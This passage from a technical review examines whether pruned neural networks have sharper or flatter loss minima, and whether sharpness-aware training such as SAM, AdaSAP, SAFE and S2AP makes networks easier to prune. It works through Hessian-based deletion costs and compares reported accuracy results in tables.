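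In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues studied how the disruption from pruning affects the final network. They define stability as the fraction of test accuracy that remains immediately after a removal. They pruned whole filters from the last four convolutional layers of VGG11 while it trained on CIFAR-10, eliminating 42% of the network's weights and letting it recover between removals. Removing the largest filters was less stable than removing the smallest, and removing 13% of a layer at a time was less stable than removing 1%.

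Less stable pruning led to flatter networks. Across 60 networks, ten for each of six training procedures, the correlation between stability and the trace of the Hessian was 0.55. Two of the procedures, training without pruning and training the smaller architecture from the start, both count as perfectly stable, so the number of weights cannot explain the whole pattern.

Bartoldson and colleagues compare pruning to adding noise during training. Setting filters to zero for 50 batches and then letting them train again gave nearly the same final accuracy as removing them permanently. The proposed mechanism resembles that of evolution strategies. A network that must keep working under repeated disturbance may settle where disturbances do less harm.

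### Which disagreements the measurements explain

The table compares the studies. "Reset" means that each round of training began again from the original or early weights.

| Study | Measure | Perturbation | Retraining | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and Sprekeler | Parabola, steps −1 to 1 | Unscaled Gaussian; mask not stated | Reset | Test | Sharper with sparsity, less so for evolution |
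| Tartaglione and colleagues | Top five eigenvalues | Mask not stated | Gradual, or one reset | Training | Gradual sharper than one-shot |
| Sakamoto and Sato | Trace | Surviving weights | Reset | Not stated for the trace | Sharper from 90% to 95% |
| Saleem and colleagues | Top 100 eigenvalues | Survivors, with or without the latest deletions | Reset | Training | Flatter to 67%, then sharper |
| *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* | Top eigenvalue | Nonzero weights | Pruned during training | Not stated | Flatter with sparsity |
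| Bartoldson and colleagues | Trace | Whole filters removed | Training continues | Test | Flatter with unstable pruning |
| Bain | Plots judged by eye | Filter-normalised; mask not stated | Reset | Test | Flatter with sparsity |
| McDermott and Parhi | Hessian diagonal | One weight at a time; coverage not stated | Reset | Training | Mixed |

Some of these results do not conflict, because the studies measured sharpness against different baselines. Tartaglione and colleagues compared two ways of training the same sparse network, and Bartoldson and colleagues mainly compared ways of pruning. Both results are compatible with curvature either rising or falling as sparsity increases.

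The range of sparsity tested explains more of the disagreement. In Saleem and colleagues' experiment, pruning flattened the network up to 67% sparsity, and further pruning sharpened it. Bartoldson and colleagues removed 42% of the weights, while Sakamoto and Sato started at 90%, so their results would be compatible with this pattern. There is little evidence, though, that other networks have their lowest curvature at the same sparsity.

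The result can reverse depending on whether the measurement includes the deleted weights, as it did in Saleem and colleagues' first round. Sakamoto and Sato describe a third option: restoring the deleted weights and training the whole network again before measuring it. They report that He and colleagues did this in 2022 and found winning tickets sharper than the original network. This method measures the minimum that the restored network reaches after retraining, which may differ from the one the sparse network occupied.

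Sakamoto and Sato use a PAC-Bayes bound to justify perturbing only the weights that remain after pruning. Under their prior, each weight is either exactly zero or close to its starting value. Pruned weights then receive no noise, and each remaining weight adds to the complexity term according to how far it has moved from its starting value.

The mask alone makes the KL divergence large. At 90% sparsity, each kept weight adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and each deleted weight adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so the mask contributes about 88,000. With 50,000 training examples, the complexity term of the PAC-Bayes bound is at least √(88,000/100,000) = 0.94, even if no surviving weight has moved. For a loss between 0 and 1, such a bound guarantees almost nothing. It can still help to compare networks of equal sparsity, because the mask adds the same amount to the KL divergence for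 each. In Sakamoto and Sato's experiments, the bound separated winning tickets from failed ones better than a bound using a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

How the noise was scaled may explain why Bain's plots became flatter while Lange and Sprekeler's became sharper. Lange and Sprekeler kept the dense network's scale throughout, whereas Bain's noise may shrink along with the pruned network's filters. Repeating both sets of plots with masked directions and a common scale would test this.

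These differences do not explain why the ImageNet study of ResNet-50 disagrees with Sakamoto and Sato. Both restricted the Hessian to surviving weights and covered 90% and 95% sparsity, but one found more curvature at 95% and the other found less. The Hessian's trace can rise while its top eigenvalue falls if the curvature spreads over more directions, but neither study reports both measures. The ImageNet study also used label smoothing, much longer training and masks that changed during training, any of which could affect the result.

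The disagreement over gradual and one-shot pruning also remains. Both groups looked at the largest Hessian eigenvalues of the training loss, so the type of measure does not obviously explain it. Their networks, sparsities, pruning rules and masks all differed. Training each mask with and without a reset could show whether the mask or the training matters more.

### Whether the sharper networks generalised worse

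In Lange and Sprekeler's image tasks, networks trained by gradient descent lost accuracy faster at high sparsity, where their curvature also rose fastest. Evolved networks stayed flatter and could still be trained at higher sparsity. At moderate sparsity, the evolved networks were often only as accurate as those trained by gradient descent, and sometimes less accurate, despite their flatter minima.

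The strongest evidence that flatter pruned networks generalise better comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.59 between the trace of the Hessian and test accuracy. All the networks classified every training image correctly, so higher test accuracy meant a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. How much the gradient varies between examples had a stronger correlation with test accuracy, −0.71. Test accuracy ranged only from about 85% to 86.5%.

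They computed both measures on test data, where poor predictions can themselves raise the curvature, and this weakens the case that flatness causes better generalisation. The noise from pruning could also improve generalisation in some way unrelated to curvature. Once pruning was disruptive enough, further disruption stopped helping and could lower accuracy.

Sakamoto and Sato made a more direct comparison by training pruned networks with and without SAM. The table shows the results at 95% sparsity, with ordinary SGD on the left of each cell and SAM on the right.

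| Network and data | Trace | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 10 classes | 1,786 → 791 | 87.3 → 87.3 |
| ResNet-20, 100 classes | 6,340 → 758 | 45.2 → 45.2 |
| VGG16, 10 classes | 171 → 79 | 91.8 → 93.1 |
| VGG16, 100 classes | 411 → 226 | 66.4 → 70.5 |

The largest reduction in trace, to about an eighth of its original value, did not improve accuracy. For VGG16, much smaller reductions came with gains of 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that VGG16 has enough weights left to find a solution that is both flat and a good fit, while the smaller ResNet-20 does not.

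They also tried a method that minimises the average loss under noise. Testing both methods at two levels of sparsity on four combinations of network and data gave 16 comparisons. The trace fell in all 16, and accuracy rose in 13. But they chose each method's strength from four options by test accuracy, which favours the new methods and matters most where the gains are only a few tenths of a point.

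The sharper network did better in several other comparisons. Tartaglione and colleagues' gradually pruned network is one example. On ImageNet, 95% sparse networks trained with AC/DC reached about 75% accuracy after 100 passes through the data and 77.5% after 1,000. The longer training made the networks sharper, but it also improved their fit, so the accuracy gain can't be credited to sharpness.

Bain found flatter plots for randomly pruned networks than for winning tickets of the same sparsity, but the random networks ended up 16 percentage points less accurate. He describes their landscape as a "gradient desert", where slopes are so small that training may stall. A network that has learned little can be in a very flat region because few changes to its weights make its predictions much better or worse. Arguments for flat minima concern networks that fit their training data, so this comparison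 hardly tests those arguments.

Bain's test with batch sizes is more relevant. He trained an unpruned LeNet-5 on photographs of clothing, using five batch sizes between 2 and 16,000. The minimum looked flat with the smallest batches, became deeper and sharper as the batches grew, and then flattened again. Accuracy was best for batch sizes between 160 and 1,600, so the flattest-looking networks were not the most accurate. Bain takes this as evidence against the link that Li and colleagues drew between filter-normalised plots and generalisation, although he too judged sharpness by eye.

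Label quality can also determine which network does better. With clean labels, Sakamoto and Sato's sparse networks lost accuracy when the learning rate was too high, even though their minima were flatter. When Sakamoto and Sato randomly changed many of the training labels, accuracy generally kept improving as the learning rate rose. Fitting the training set closely helps when its labels are right, but when many are wrong it also means memorising mistakes, which the higher learning rate may have limited.

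## Whether flatter networks are easier to prune

If the loss rises slowly around the trained weights, setting some of them to zero should do less damage, so it might be possible to remove more weights from a network that is flat before pruning. The damage also depends on how large the deleted weights are.

### The cost of deleting a weight

Deleting weights is a displacement δ, with δᵢ = −wᵢ for each deleted weight and zero for the rest. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the second-order expansion gives

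rise in loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used second derivatives to choose which weights to delete, rather than assuming that the smallest ones matter least. If we ignore the off-diagonal entries of H, each weight has its own cost:

½ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 1, as in the two-weight valley, and the trained weights are 0.1 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one. Deleting the smaller weight raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while deleting the larger one raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight, even though this raises the loss four times as much.

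The diagonal form can be badly wrong when weights interact. If the valley lies at 45 degrees to the axes, the diagonal entries are 50.5 and the off-diagonal ones can be 49.5. For two weights of 0.1, the diagonal form predicts that deleting both raises the loss by 0.505, but deleting them raises it by 1.00. If the weights are 0.1 and −0.1, the prediction is the same, but the loss rises by only 0.01.

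Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, use the whole Hessian and also adjust the remaining weights. In the rotated valley, deleting one weight of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25, but moving the other by 0.098 to compensate reduces the increase to 0.01. They report removing more weights than earlier methods could at the same training error.

For modern networks, the diagonal of the Hessian is much easier to estimate than the whole matrix. Multiplying each entry of a random vector η by the matching entry of Hη gives Hᵢᵢ on average. This requires computing Hη, which a parabola fit does not provide. In *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2026) used such estimates to prune untrained networks. On several image datasets, their approach matched or beat existing methods that prune before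 training.

The second-order cost is reliable only for small displacements near a minimum. Away from a minimum, the slope also contributes to the change in loss, and a negative Hᵢᵢ makes deletion look beneficial. Deleting several weights can also move the network far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. For the two-weight ReLU network with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², deleting both weights from (1, 1) raises the loss by 0.5, but the full second-order formula predicts an increase of 2.

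Confident predictions cause the opposite error: pruning a very confident network can raise the loss much more than the estimate from curvature. The one-weight classifier with w = 5 had a curvature of 0.0066, so deleting its weight should raise the loss by an estimated 0.08. The loss actually rises by 0.69, because the classifier can then only guess.

The trace is not the most relevant measure of flatness for pruning either. Rescaling the ReLU network from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the trace from 2 to 100, but deleting either weight still increases the loss by 0.5. Adaptive sharpness is more relevant because its average version, the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, is twice the sum of the loss increases that the diagonal approximation predicts for deleting each weight separately.

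### How much one round can remove

Retraining can repair some of the damage from pruning, so a large rise in loss after deleting weights does not rule out a good sparse network. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead examine whether retraining the remaining weights can still reach the low-loss region around the old solution.

If the loss is quadratic, the region where it rises by at most ε is an ellipsoid with radius rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) along the i-th eigenvector, so it is longest in the flattest directions. Pruning confines the network to a subspace in which the deleted weights stay at zero. Paul and colleagues treat this as a random subspace whose centre, the pruned network, is at a distance R from the old solution. If M weights remained before the round, the subspace probably meets the ellipsoid when the number of weights kept exceeds

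M − Σᵢ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

Substituting for rᵢ turns this into

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where α = 2ε/R²

This is the soft rank of the Hessian, which Shoham and colleagues used to estimate the generalisation gap. Here, the tolerated loss and the distance determine α instead of weight decay. The table applies the formula to invented networks with 1,000 weights and α = 0.1.

| Curvatures | Trace | Weights to keep |
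|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10, 900 of 0.01 | 1,009 | 181 |
| 100 of 100, 900 of 0.01 | 10,009 | 182 |
| 100 of 10, 900 of 0.1 | 1,090 | 549 |
| 1,000 of 0.5 | 500 | 833 |

On this account, having many nearly flat directions makes a network easier to prune. Making the steep directions ten times steeper hardly changes the limit, while making the flat ones steeper triples it. The network with the lowest trace has to keep the most weights.

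Paul and colleagues estimated the full range of eigenvalues for image classifiers and compared the pruning limits these predicted with experiments. The limits predicted fairly well when random pruning would succeed or fail. The landscape became sharper in later rounds, and the largest fraction of weights that one round could remove fell. Magnitude pruning sometimes went beyond the predicted limit because deleting the smallest 20% of the weights moved the network in a flatter direction than deleting a random 20%, as plots of the test error showed.

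The distance R matters as well. Retraining at a high learning rate produced new small weights, which the next round could remove without moving the network far. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produced fewer and stopped working at a lower sparsity. Paul and colleagues also tried choosing the fraction of weights to prune in each round so that the pruned network stayed inside the low-error region. On 100 classes of photographs, this method needed 7 rounds to reach a sparsity that took 11 rounds when each round pruned a fixed 20%.

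These experiments track networks through successive rounds of pruning, so the networks have fewer weights left as they become sharper. The experiments do not compare flat and sharp networks of the same size.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, derive the same limit for pruning in a single step. They define the "pruning ratio" as the fraction of weights kept, so when they write that flatter networks have a smaller pruning ratio, they mean that flatter networks can be sparser. They also relate the limit to the trace:

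lowest fraction kept ≤ R² × trace(H) / (R² × trace(H) + 2εN)

A low trace therefore guarantees a low limit, but the limit can also be low when the trace is high. For the first network in the table, the trace gives an upper bound of 910 weights, although 181 are enough.

The predictions were accurate in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' settings. For ResNet-18 on 100 classes, for example, the predicted minimum was 1.5% of the weights and the actual minimum was 2.0%. For VGG16 on ten classes, both were 0.8%. Paul and colleagues' predictions matched less well, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a method that misses many eigenvalues close to zero. They add an estimate of the missing eigenvalues.

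However, they trained every network with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights almost to zero. Deleting those weights barely changes the network's weights overall, whatever its curvature. The agreement is good evidence for the formula under these conditions, but they did not vary flatness to test whether the limit changed with it.

### Sharpness-aware training and pruning

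In an early test, *Train Flat, Then Compress* (Na, Mehta and Strubell, 2022) used SAM while fine-tuning and iteratively pruning BERT, and concluded that SAM makes models more compressible. *SAFE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At 98% sparsity, it reached 36.0% accuracy when sparsity rose at a constant rate and 89.2% when most of the weights were pruned early. Gradual magnitude pruning without SAM reached 89.4%, although its training settings may have differed. The pruning schedule mattered far more than SAM here, and *SAFE* did not measure the sharpness of these networks.

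Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, apply more pressure where they expect to prune. Their method, AdaSAP, removes whole channels, which are groups of weights that produce one output map. It has three stages:

1. Train with sharpness-aware steps that use a larger radius for less important channels, so that these end up in flatter directions.
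2. Remove the least important channels gradually while training continues.
3. Train the pruned network with the same radius for every channel.

The table compares AdaSAP with ordinary magnitude pruning. Both start from a ResNet-50 with 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 42.5% on corrupted versions of its photographs. The left result in each cell is for magnitude pruning.

| Weights left | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
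|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 73.8 → 74.6 | 35.3 → 37.3 |
| 40 to 44% | 76.8 → 77.3 | 39.3 → 41.2 |
| About 77% | 77.3 → 78.3 | 40.7 → 43.2 |

AdaSAP's gains are no larger when it removes more of the network. We would expect them to grow if the method worked mainly by making pruning less harmful. Sharpness-aware training may instead improve the network whatever its size.

Bair and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a fixed radius. Before pruning, it was 0.037 with AdaSAP and 0.039 with a baseline that estimates how much each channel affects the loss. Immediately after pruning to about 40%, it was 0.039 with AdaSAP and 0.044 with the baseline. The AdaSAP network was flatter after pruning, but the difference beforehand was only 5%, and both measurements preceded the final training stage.

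The evidence for using different radii is also less clear than it looks. At 20% of the original size, SAM reached 73.6% with a uniform radius and 74.4% with adaptive radii. But the uniform version used the baseline's rule for choosing channels, while the adaptive version chose them by magnitude, a rule that reached 73.8% without sharpness-aware training.

### Searching for sparse and flat solutions together

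SAFE combines sparsity and flatness in one objective. It looks for weights w, of which at most k are nonzero, that minimise

the maximum of L(w + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

The perturbation δ can also change the zero weights, so the objective favors flatness in the full weight space, not only among the weights that remain after pruning.

The algorithm works with the dense weights w, a sparse copy z and a running total u of the differences between them. It repeats these steps:

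1. Update w with a SAM step, then pull it towards the sparse copy by subtracting a multiple of w − z + u.
2. Every 32 updates, set z to the k largest entries of w + u and make the others zero.
3. Add w − z to u.

Suppose w is (0.9, 0.2) and only one weight can stay. The first sparse copy, z, is (0.9, 0), and u becomes (0, 0.2), so the pull on the second weight is proportional to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If that weight is still 0.2 at the next update of z, this sum grows to 0.6. The pull keeps growing until the weight shrinks, so most of the pruning happens gradually. At the end, SAFE deletes all but the k largest weights and recomputes the batch-normalisation averages, with no further training.

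The main comparison is with ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which uses the same kind of splitting without SAM. The table shows validation accuracy in percent, with ADMM on the left.

| Network and data | 90% sparse | 95% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 10 classes | 91.9 → 93.4 | 90.0 → 92.6 | 82.3 → 87.5 | 73.7 → 79.6 |
| VGG-19, 10 classes | 93.9 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.4 | 92.5 → 93.9 | 88.5 → 93.6 |
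| ResNet-32, 100 classes | 70.9 → 73.9 | 68.7 → 72.3 | 49.1 → 62.8 | 12.3 → 51.5 |
| VGG-19, 100 classes | 72.9 → 73.7 | 71.2 → 72.8 | 67.2 → 70.0 | 43.4 → 67.2 |

Unlike AdaSAP's gains, these are largest at extreme sparsity, as one would expect if flatness made the final deletion less harmful. But much of the 39-point gain for ResNet-32 comes from ADMM's collapse. Gradual magnitude pruning reached 42.9% in the same test, only 8.6 points below SAFE. Lee and colleagues also tuned the strength of SAFE's pull for each setting but ran the competing methods with their defaults.

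They measured sharpness only on a small classifier of handwritten digits at 90% sparsity, where SAFE gave a lower top Hessian eigenvalue than ADMM. They assume that SAFE also lowered this eigenvalue for the networks in the table.

Results for language models were mixed. With 60% of the weights removed from LLaMA-2 7B, SAFE had a perplexity of 9.2 on one set of text, compared with 9.6 for the best earlier method (lower is better). On LLaMA-3 8B, SAFE was worse, at 15.9 compared with 14.0. A version of SAFE that also considers the size of each weight's inputs when choosing what to delete did better than both, at 8.3 on LLaMA-2 and 12.2 on LLaMA-3. It used the same sharpness-aware training, so the improvement came from a better choice of which weights to delete.

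### Flattening the loss over pruning scores

*S2AP* works with the loss as a function of pruning scores rather than weights. It extends methods that prune networks while keeping them resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. These methods give each weight a score and keep the weights with the highest scores. They adjust the scores to lower the loss under attack while the weights stay fixed. S2AP updates the scores with steps like those SAM uses for weights.

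The true loss is a step function of the scores, since it changes only when one weight's score overtakes another's. To get a gradient, the methods treat the mask as if it changed at the same rate as the scores. Under that assumption, the curvature for scores i and j is wᵢwⱼHᵢⱼ, and each diagonal entry is twice the increase in loss that *Optimal Brain Damage* estimates for deleting that weight. Flatness over scores is therefore related to how much deleting individual weights changes the loss, but it is not the same as flatness over weights.

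For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding S2AP to two existing methods, HARP and HYDRA, raised accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 1.3 points at sparsities from 80% to 99%. At 99% sparsity, HARP's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 43.0%. The top eigenvalue over the scores fell, and the mask changed less during the search. However, S2AP also uses a sharpness-aware method to fine-tune the surviving weights, so the gains may not come from flatter scores alone.

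### Better generalisation or easier deletion

A method can improve a pruned network by making the dense network better or by reducing the accuracy lost to pruning. Telling these effects apart requires measuring accuracy before and after pruning, without retraining in between. *Weight Concentration Regularization for Improving Pruning Robustness Under High Sparsity* reports both measurements. It also tests a penalty that concentrates the total size of the weights in a few large ones and pushes the rest towards zero. Each table cell shows accuracy before and after pruning.

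| Training | ResNet-18, 10 classes, 92% sparse | WideResNet, 100 classes, 92% sparse | Vision transformer, 100 classes, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 92.8 → 31.6 | 75.9 → 2.9 | 89.8 → 51.1 |
| SAM | 95.2 → 87.2 | 78.4 → 4.3 | 87.4 → 64.1 |
| SGD with the penalty | 92.6 → 80.2 | 75.8 → 10.9 | 89.8 → 73.7 |
| SAM with the penalty | 94.1 → 93.9 | 79.5 → 78.0 | 87.8 → 85.0 |

SAM can improve generalisation and tolerance of pruning separately. It made the dense vision transformer worse but the pruned one 13 points better, so it increased tolerance without improving generalisation. It improved the dense WideResNet by 2.5 points but barely increased its tolerance of pruning. For ResNet-18 it improved both, but the increase in tolerance was far larger than the gain in generalisation.

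The penalty's effect is consistent with the fact that the increase in loss from deleting a weight depends on the weight's square, so deleting a weight close to zero raises the loss little even in a fairly steep direction. In the WideResNet, SAM and the penalty together preserved nearly all the accuracy, but neither was enough alone. In separate runs with ResNet-18, however, the penalty also lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue, so its benefit may not come from weight size alone.

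These experiments are better evidence that sharpness-aware training helps networks tolerate deletion than that flatness helps sparse networks generalise. AdaSAP's steady gains after retraining and Lee and colleagues' tests with wrong labels do suggest better generalisation. With 25% of the training labels wrong, SAFE was 13.6 points more accurate than ADMM at 70% sparsity and 12.2 points at 95%. With 75% wrong, the advantage shrank from 34.4 points to 24.6 over the same range. Since the advantage was already large at the lowest sparsity and shrank as more weights were removed, it probably comes from memorising fewer wrong labels. It is uncertain whether flatness itself causes this, because SAM changes more than curvature and Lee and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of these networks.
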